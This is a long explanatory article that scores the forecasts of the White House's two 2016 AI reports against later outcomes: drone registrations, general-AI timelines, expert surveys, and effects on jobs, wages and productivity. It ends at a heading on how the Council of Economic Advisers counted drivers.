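# The Obama White House's 2016 AI Reports and How Their Forecasts Turned Out

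## The two reports and how to score their predictions

In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published two reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on 12 October and surveyed the technology, its uses and the questions it raised for government. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed on 20 December and covered jobs, wages and policies that might soften the impact on workers. Together, the reports judged human-level AI to be at least decades away, expected automation to hurt low-paid workers most, and advised agencies to start from existing regulations.

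The White House issued the reports in response to a run of progress in AI that had begun around 2010 and surprised many specialists. On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

### Who wrote them

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set up an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI to coordinate the agencies' work, advise on policy and monitor the field. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired it. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor, NASA and the CIA.

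The subcommittee wrote the October report after a summer of public consultation. Between 24 May and 7 July, the science office co-hosted five workshops, in Washington, Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, on subjects including law, safety and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a public request for comments drew 161 responses. The consultation matters for scoring because many of the report's predictions are second-hand. Officials relayed what researchers, companies or other agencies expected, and sometimes added that they agreed.

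The December report was written because the October report recommended it. A White House post, also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, explained that the NSTC had recommended a study of the economic effects by the end of 2016. Staff from five White House offices worked on it. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the President's in-house economists, made the job estimates. Its chair, Jason Furman, signed the opening letter with four other officials, two of whom, the science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith, had also signed the October letter.

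### Narrow and general AI

Most of the long-range statements depend on the distinction between narrow and general AI, which the NSTC drew early in the October report. Narrow AI covers systems built for particular applications, such as playing strategic games, translating, recognising images or driving a car. The NSTC stressed that these were separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could simply extend one solution to produce generally intelligent behaviour.

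General AI, by contrast, was a "notional future AI system" whose behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A scorer has to decide which person sets the standard, such as an average adult or a leading specialist, and how literally to take "full range". Read strictly, the definition excludes a system that outperforms mathematicians but fails at some ordinary mental chore. In their cover letter, Holdren and Smith referred more loosely to machines showing "broadly-applicable intelligence" comparable to that of humans. A system could plausibly meet that description sooner.

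### What can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires an event that outsiders can recognise, a date by which it should happen, and a probability. Old forecasts seldom include all three. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead. He reported that he could learn little from it, largely because forecasters had been vague about events and had rarely put numbers on their confidence. He contrasted a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The 1964 forecast is hard to score because it is unclear, for example, whether a program that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else would count.

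The two White House reports also mix statements of different kinds, and each kind needs its own treatment.

A plain forecast describes what will happen. The NSTC's figure for commercial drones in August 2017, worked through below, is one.

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if something else happens first. The NSTC wrote that if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, monitoring progress in AI might become harder and public concern might grow. If the laboratories had stayed open, this forecast would have been neither right nor wrong. Even when the condition is met, a forecast that something "may" happen is not wrong if it doesn't happen.

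A recommendation is neither true nor false, but it may rest on a prediction that can be scored. The NSTC urged the government to invest in an automated air traffic management system that could handle autonomous and piloted aircraft together. It expected that the existing system, which relied on people talking to each other, probably could not cope with future traffic. A scorer can test that expectation separately from whether the government took the advice.

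In its post releasing the December report, the White House said that on the available evidence "it is not possible to make specific predictions". Instead it gave a range, from no large new effects on the economy to a bigger shock to the job market that would leave many more workers needing retraining. Almost any outcome would fall within that range, though it may well have been sound advice to policymakers in 2016. The post also said, more firmly, that drivers and cashiers at a minimum were likely to be displaced or have their jobs restructured, and that claim is easier to score.

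### The drone forecast

The forecast about drones is the easiest to score in either report. The NSTC cited a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that more than 600,000 drones would be registered for commercial use by August 2017. Registrations can be counted, the deadline was ten months away, and the FAA keeps the register.

The forecast of 600,000 commercial drones within a year was far too high. On 6 September 2017 the FAA (2017) announced that owners had registered more than 80,000 drones for commercial and government purposes since August 2016, when a new rule allowed routine commercial flights. About 20,000 commercial drones were already registered when the rule took effect, according to MPR News' *FAA expects 600,000 commercial drones in the air within a year* (2016). The total was therefore roughly 100,000, a sixth of the forecast. The Center for the Study of the Drone's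 *Drone Registrations*, an analysis of the FAA's database, counted 106,739 non-hobbyist drones on 31 October 2017, two months past the deadline.

Some of the error arose when the NSTC restated the FAA's figures. The NSTC cited the FAA's annual aerospace forecast. *FAA releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* (General Aviation News, 2016) reported that the forecast expected 600,000 commercial drones to be sold in 2016. Michael Huerta, the head of the FAA, repeated the figure at a press conference in August. According to MPR News, he said there "could be as many as 600,000" in commercial use during the rule's first year. The NSTC turned these figures for sales and use into a prediction of at least 600,000 registrations. Huerta's statement was almost impossible to falsify, since any number up to 600,000 was consistent with it, but the NSTC's prediction could be tested and turned out to be wrong.

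The original forecast of 600,000 sales in 2016 was probably far too high as well, so loose copying doesn't explain the whole error. In March 2017 the FAA estimated that the whole commercial fleet had 42,000 aircraft at the end of 2016 and forecast about 442,000 by 2021, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Forecasts Growth of Commercial and Hobbyist UAS*. A fleet of 42,000 is hard to reconcile with 600,000 sales that year. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 453,635 commercial registrations as of November 2025, still fewer than the number forecast for 2017.

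### From "very unlikely" to "unlikely"

The most consequential forecast in the October report gives no numerical probability. In the cover letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level in the next 20 years. The December letter, ten weeks later, repeated the sentence almost word for word but dropped "very". The December wording comes from the release-day copy, which carries an embargo notice for 4:30 p.m. on 20 December, and a later printing could in principle differ.

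The missing "very" changes the probability range on the scale that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published for US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a range to each of seven expressions. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, so the two letters fall in separate bands that meet only at 20 percent.

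The usual way to score such a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Taking 10 percent for "very unlikely" and 30 percent for "unlikely" gives these results:

| Wording | ODNI range | Illustrative value | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
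|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" (October) | 5–20% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "Unlikely" (December) | 20–45% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The October wording scores slightly better if human-level AI does not arrive (0.01 against 0.09, where lower is better) and much worse if it does (0.81 against 0.49). Because the possible loss of 0.32 is four times the possible gain of 0.08, its 10 percent forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is below 20 percent.

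The scorer translated the reports' wording into these probabilities. Nobody who signed either letter gave a figure, and the directive binds only the intelligence agencies, although the ODNI and the CIA both had seats on Felten's subcommittee. The scores also depend on which number the scorer picks within a band. "Unlikely" read as 20 percent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while at 45 percent the scores are about 0.30 and 0.20. The drone forecast needs less interpretation, and it scores 1 if "will exceed" expressed certainty.

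It is also unclear whether the change was deliberate. Furman and his colleagues may have thought the October wording too confident, or an editor may have cut an adverb. The December letter gives no reason. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to state how a major judgment differs from earlier published ones, and a similar statement in the letter would have settled the question. Without one, the dropped word is weak evidence that the White House changed its mind.

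Both forecasts run until late 2036 and can't be settled before then unless human-level AI arrives. Even a good score might not show much skill. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can build a good record by sticking to easy questions, and that a fair test compares the forecast with a naive baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time.

### The coin-flip warning

The cover letter's forecast looks 20 years ahead, and the NSTC knew that such forecasts had a poor reputation. In a footnote to the October report, it cited a 2012 review by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, as one of the largest studies of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years. By the NSTC's account, Mullins found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead "were rarely better than coin-flips".

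Mullins and three co-authors later published a journal article from the same research that complicates the warning. The article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and the length of time it covered had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. That fits the footnote. But forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than those about other technologies, and the researchers could not explain why from their data. Forecasts from government documents took more interpretation to score than others and succeeded about as often.

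Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone, covering economics, population and energy as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could verify 435 of them. A forecast counted as correct if the event fell within 30 percent of the forecast period of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this test, forecasts at every horizon, including those of more than 20 years, were more accurate than uninformed guesses, and accuracy did not differ between horizons. Mullins also described the earlier result more mildly than the NSTC had, saying that long-term technology forecasts were less accurate than shorter ones.

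Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the 2018 follow-up, wrote that he did not find the random-guessing baselines convincing in either that study or the 2013 article, which rests on the same data as the 2012 review. A coin flip is a natural baseline when a question has two equally likely answers, but most of the old forecasts were not of that kind, so researchers had to invent a random guesser to compare them with. His objection weakens both the finding that long-range forecasts are no better than chance and the finding that they are better.

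He also objected that the 2018 study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. The forecast in the White House letters doesn't fit that description well, because Holdren and Smith gave only a period in which they did not expect human-level AI. A poor record of predicting when technologies will arrive is weak evidence about the reliability of predictions that one won't arrive within a given period.

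## General AI judged at least decades away

The NSTC's October report made one main forecast about general AI, that it would not arrive "for at least decades". The report described this as the consensus of private-sector experts, and the council's Committee on Technology agreed. Taken literally, that means 2036 at the earliest, which matches the 20 years in the cover letter. Unlike the letter, the report gave reasons that can now be judged.

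### Why the NSTC thought general AI was remote

The NSTC described a "broad chasm" between the systems of 2016 and general AI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems and had made little headway, which the NSTC attributed to the apparent need for separate methods in each application. On this view, a program that wins at a strategic game brings general AI no closer, because its methods are of little use for a task like translation. In a footnote, the NSTC called it "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from one solved task to a much wider range of abilities.

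The NSTC also pointed to past over-optimism about AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The NSTC also called early predictions about automatic translation "wildly optimistic", because the technology had become usable only in the several years before its report. It cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI about 20 years away.

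This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts an early date for general AI, but a much weaker reason to expect a long wait. Because general AI has not arrived, every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and that would be true whether general AI was five years away or a hundred.

Researchers at the workshops gave officials more direct evidence. They were optimistic that rapid progress would continue but saw "no clear path toward General AI". That was probably a fair description of the field in 2016, and it was the best support the NSTC had for its forecast.

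### Whether the experts agreed

The NSTC's claim of a consensus that general AI was at least decades away is hard to reconcile with its own footnotes. The footnote to that claim gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, only 14 years after the report, to centuries away. Later in the report, the NSTC cited a survey in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the end of the cover letter's forecast period.

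That survey was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which had circulated in a shorter version since 2014. The two philosophers asked four groups, including people at conferences on general AI and the most-cited AI researchers, for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The most-cited researchers gave a later year, 2050, for a 50 percent chance.

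In the summer of 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked a similar question in a second survey, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The results came out in 2017, too late for the NSTC to use. The survey used a stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of this within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

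None of the surveys asked about 2036, but a straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates gives a rough figure:

| Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 22% |

On the intelligence agencies' scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, which is below all three figures. The October letter was therefore more confident than the experts, and much more confident than the survey the NSTC cited. The December letter used only "unlikely", which means 20 to 45 percent and fits all three figures.

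The gap between the October letter and the experts may be smaller than it appears in the table. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could handle most professions, which is easier than the NSTC's "full range of cognitive tasks", so their respondents were predicting something that should happen sooner. Wording also greatly affects the answers in these surveys. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in three ways to reduce this effect. When it asked first about automating particular occupations and then about automating all of them, the date by which respondents saw an even chance was later, more than a century away.

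Surveys of this kind have a mixed record. AI Impacts' respondents also predicted when AI would reach narrower milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in 2023, checked the predictions that had come due. Experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, all by small margins. Some later forecasts were too cautious. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The site belongs to campaigners who had reason to pick a striking miss, and one question is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

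### The three milestones

At the workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. The NSTC sorted the answers into three kinds of milestone: success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaces several, and solutions to specific technical problems such as transfer learning. It set no dates, so readers can check only whether each milestone has been reached.

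The NSTC's example of a broader task was a robot doing the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Stone (2025), a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, wrote in a retrospective in *Artificial Intelligence* that autonomous vacuum cleaners were still the only really successful home robots in early 2025. Humanoid robots were getting cheaper and more impressive, but Stone thought that reliable, affordable hardware remained very difficult to build and that home robots needed breakthroughs in handling objects, especially while moving around. His projections for the next 15 years were much the same as those he had made a decade earlier. Robots clearly did not meet the NSTC's standard then, and they very probably still do not in December 2026.

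The example may also have been a poor one, because the NSTC defined general AI by cognitive tasks and the obstacles Stone cited are largely motors, sensors and cost. A system could meet that definition without having a body that can clean a bath.

Progress has been much faster on unstructured tasks done on a screen. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a program into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the program has to work out the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when the testers preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Such models fit the milestone's general description of a single system covering a wider range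 of less structured tasks well, though they don't fit its example.

The NSTC wanted to see a single method handle a range of applications that had previously needed several. Large language models meet that description. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in a text, and the same model can then translate, write software, answer science questions and operate a computer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters the task gains abilities far beyond it.

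The unification is incomplete. Stone pointed out that developers were embedding language models in larger systems with separate parts for perception, memory and planning, in which the model might play a limited role. He also described AI as a collection of many technologies, and his examples include a racing program that learned by trial and error in a driving simulator and beat champions. But the NSTC's milestone required only one method that covered a larger domain, and by that wording it has been met.

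**Transfer learning** means applying what a program has learned from one task to another. The NSTC imagined a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Part of this happened within about a month of the report. In November 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google described a single translation system trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples. It could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, a pair missing from its training data, though less accurately than a system that went through English.

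Language models went much further. In a 2023 essay that Musser describes, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that general AI had already arrived, because the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Translation between unusual pairs of languages and verse on request became ordinary uses, so this milestone has been met too. However, a model trained on a large part of the internet has already processed plenty of Russian poetry, so its verse is not clean evidence that skill carried over from translation. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence, because the environments were new.

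The outcomes for single methods and transfer learning count heavily against the NSTC's technical argument. The NSTC saw a chasm between narrow and general AI because each application needed its own methods, but within a decade that had stopped being true for a very wide range of applications. Next-word prediction is about as narrow as a task can be, yet extending it produced the kind of breadth that the NSTC thought nobody could get by extending a narrow solution. The NSTC was right that such attempts had made little headway up to then, but that history turned out to be a bad guide to the following ten years.

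### What the AI100 panels expected

Other experts shared the NSTC's expectation of slow progress towards general AI. The NSTC cited the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel of experts every five years. Stone led the first panel, whose 17 members wrote in September 2016 that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon".

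Stone quoted that passage in 2025 and said he still stood by it. He found the new language models very impressive but nowhere near fully replicating human intelligence, let alone surpassing it. He listed the games in which AI had surpassed the best human players since the late 1990s, from chess to simulated car racing, and noted its "surprisingly strong" performance on olympiad mathematics in 2024. He suspected that games and online work would remain far easier for AI to master than physical work. That guess has held up well, and the 2016 panel was right about robots.

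The third panel, which published its report on 10 November 2026, was much less reassuring. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Norvig. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions. AI was already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, "all fields that were believed to be beyond its reach". Risks once regarded as pure science fiction were emerging. Even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026.

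The panel did not declare in any of its 12 conclusions that general AI had arrived. It also thought that scaling, or building systems with ever more data and computing power, was running into limits. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the argument, which was that new high-quality data was short and the computing for leading models cost too much. The panel expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It still warned that the next five years would be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued, even though the limits on scaling could be read as a reason to expect slower progress. Given that warning, the panel had no basis for ruling out general AI by 2036, and it did not try to.

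### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control of AI in his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, thought the White House had underestimated AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a line in the October report saying that many people had compared the promise of AI to the impact of mobile computing. He wrote that the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew their comparison was too modest and had chosen it to avoid alarming the public.

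Hibbard reasoned that detailed correlations between mental behaviour and brain function show that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce brains as good as human ones and then better. Artificial brains could then differ in intelligence as much as ships differ in size. Wealthy people would buy greater intelligence and use it to earn more wealth, until ordinary people could no longer follow the discussions that decided policy.

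This argument suggests that general AI will come eventually but doesn't give a date, so it doesn't contradict "at least decades". Four in five respondents to the survey that the NSTC cited also expected human-level AI eventually. Hibbard also made one nearer-term prediction that has held up well. He wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people, and that people would adopt them as constant companions. By 2026, general-purpose AI tools had become "an everyday reality, used by millions of people", according to Wooldridge, as quoted by Constantin.

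His grander comparison is still far from proven. The 2026 AI100 panel chose the World Wide Web as a precedent, and the Web is much closer to mobile computing than to the origin of life.

### Whether general AI has arrived

Some people in the industry think the forecast has already failed. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that general AI had arrived. Both men run companies that profit if customers believe them. AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

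The strongest evidence on their side comes from mathematics. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. But the NSTC's definition was about a single system, and AGI Society noted that abilities spread across several systems do not show that any one system has them all.

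Astra's results elsewhere were much lower, including 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without human scores for comparison, these results can't show whether Astra falls short of a person, but they show that its abilities are uneven. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, yet a leading model read clock faces correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Newer models may well have closed that gap, but the example still shows why success in one very demanding field does not establish ability across "the full range".

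Researchers who have worked on general AI for decades disagree about what is missing. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate, and that the first language models were already general although they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. His objection is about efficiency, but the NSTC's definition concerned only behaviour. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Saying that it can do what he does comes close to conceding that it meets the NSTC's standard, at least for his kind of work. His criticism about creativity is hard to extend to the internal model that found the Navier–Stokes proof.

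On a strict reading of the October report, nobody has yet shown that general AI exists. But someone scoring the forecast could reasonably say that the best systems of 2026 already meet the cover letter's looser standard of "broadly-applicable intelligence".

Forecasts of when the stricter standard will be met have moved much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that shaped the debate in the early 2020s and centred on the 2050s. The post describes that date as no longer plausible. It puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (19 November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might set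 off a runaway loop. The NSTC had considered such a loop in 2016 and thought it "far from certain" that such explosive growth was likely or even possible. It considered it just as plausible that machine intelligence would go on improving gradually.

The forecast runs to 2036 and could still prove correct. Progress may slow because of the limits on data and computing that the AI100 panel described, or the best systems may remain unable to do some ordinary tasks for another ten years. But a large part of the range of dates that Astral Codex Ten describes now falls before the deadline, and the technical reason for expecting a long wait no longer holds. Someone making a new forecast in December 2026 would have no good reason to call general AI by 2036 "very unlikely".

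## Jobs, wages and self-driving vehicles

The White House's economists based their forecasts about work on narrow AI systems rather than general AI. They expected these systems to take over particular tasks within the next decade or two, and low-paid workers to suffer most.

### Who was expected to lose

The main evidence came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. In 2013 they asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, and combined the answers with employment data. They concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. The Oxford Martin School (2016), where both ran a research programme, gave the time frame as two decades, so the forecast runs until about 2033.

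The CEA sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by median hourly wage. According to the Executive Office of the President, automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more than $40. But in the accompanying chart, the axis label for the same three numbers is "median probability of automation". A median probability of 83 percent doesn't mean that 83 percent of low-paid jobs are at risk. Low-paid jobs are the most exposed on either reading, so the ranking is safer to use than the percentages.

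The CEA took the pattern as a sign that technology would keep raising demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones, a trend known as skill-biased technical change. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had found a similar pattern by education. They estimated that 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

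The OECD researchers thought that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk, because they judged jobs by their tasks, while Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations. If experts rate an occupation of 100 clerks as replaceable, but 80 of the clerks also spend much of the day calming angry customers, Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 jobs at risk. A count based on tasks might include only the other 20. Of the 155 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the OECD estimate would put about 14 million at risk, and Frey and Osborne's about 73 million.

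Both figures described what technology could do. They were not forecasts of unemployment, because employers might not adopt the technology or might hire people for new work. For comparison, the CEA noted that shrinking and closing businesses already cut about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

### Exposure to language models

Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the October report, later helped to build a measure that gives nearly the opposite ranking. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, that the Department of Labor uses to describe occupations. Survey respondents had rated how closely each ability was related to language modelling. An occupation's exposure is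 a weighted average of those ratings:

Exposure of occupation k = Σ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here Aⱼ is the rating for ability j, Lⱼₖ is how prevalent that ability is in the occupation, and Iⱼₖ is how important it is. Both sums run over all 52 abilities. Telemarketers ranked as the most exposed, followed by university teachers of literature, languages and history. Exposure rose with pay across 708 occupations.

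Language models explain only part of this reversal. An older version of the measure gave equal weight to ten uses of AI, including translation and image recognition, and its scores were almost the same as the newer version's (correlation 0.979). None of the ten uses involved robots, so manual jobs were always likely to score low. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had asked about replacement by any foreseeable technology.

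Exposure also does not mean job loss. Felten and colleagues chose the word because it is neutral about whether AI replaces workers or helps them. AI might give a telemarketer useful prompts during a call, or it might take over the job. Researchers need data on employment and pay to find out which is happening.

### Employment so far

Payroll records show no general loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

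Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent from its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were greatest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

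It is much less clear how much of this AI caused. With no adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt mainly the jobs that graduates take. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

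Some other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to check whether new graduates had more trouble finding work in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still had not risen significantly.

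These results can be partly reconciled. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted in the exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. Household surveys are also too small to measure narrow groups precisely, so they could miss a modest effect. French evidence suggests a similar pattern. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

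The CEA expected the least educated workers to be hit first, but the payroll data do not show this. The clearest warning signs are among beginners in occupations exposed to AI, including software development, which usually requires a good education. Beginners and experienced workers also diverge in jobs that do not require a degree, so experience seems to protect workers better than schooling does.

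### Wages and productivity

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council relayed the CEA's warning that automation might widen the wage gap between less-educated and more-educated workers. The gap instead narrowed for several years. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay grew fastest for the lowest-paid workers after the pandemic, undoing about a quarter of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. They attributed this mainly to employers competing for scarce workers. AI could have been adding to wage inequality at the same time, and their data end before most workplaces had begun to use language models.

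Evidence on AI's own effect on pay is thin and contradictory. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimated that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with heavy AI use, and found no detectable effect on employment. The loss was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and not significant for top earners. The CEA had feared this pattern, but one white paper is not enough to show that it was right about low earners. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted and base pay did not.

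The White House also hoped that AI would help end a slump in productivity, or output per hour worked. US productivity growth had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in 1995–2005 to 1.0 percent in 2005–2015, and the Executive Office of the President thought it plausible that the pace would pick up. Growth did pick up, averaging 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A fairer comparison is with the Bureau's figure of 1.5 percent for the previous business cycle, which began in late 2007, because the White House's 1.0 percent came from a different data set. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also puts growth at 2.1 percent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for that quarter alone, but single quarters are volatile.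 AI's share of the improvement is uncertain, since the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT.

### Creativity, social skills and dexterity

The CEA expected jobs that needed manual dexterity, creativity, social intelligence or general knowledge to "thrive", because machines were weak at all four. It was right about dexterity, since robots still struggle to handle everyday objects. Work that combines physical care with human contact is plentiful. Home health and personal care aides were the largest US occupation in May 2025, with 4.3 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But they earned an average of $17.36 an hour, about half the national mean.

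General knowledge was the worst choice on the list, because language models have a lot of it. Creativity has not proved a reliable barrier either, and the December report itself hinted at this when it mentioned AI's growing ability to do basic writing and compose music.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better where tacit knowledge matters. This distinction fits the data better than the CEA's list, and it would explain why beginners have suffered most.

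### How the CEA counted drivers

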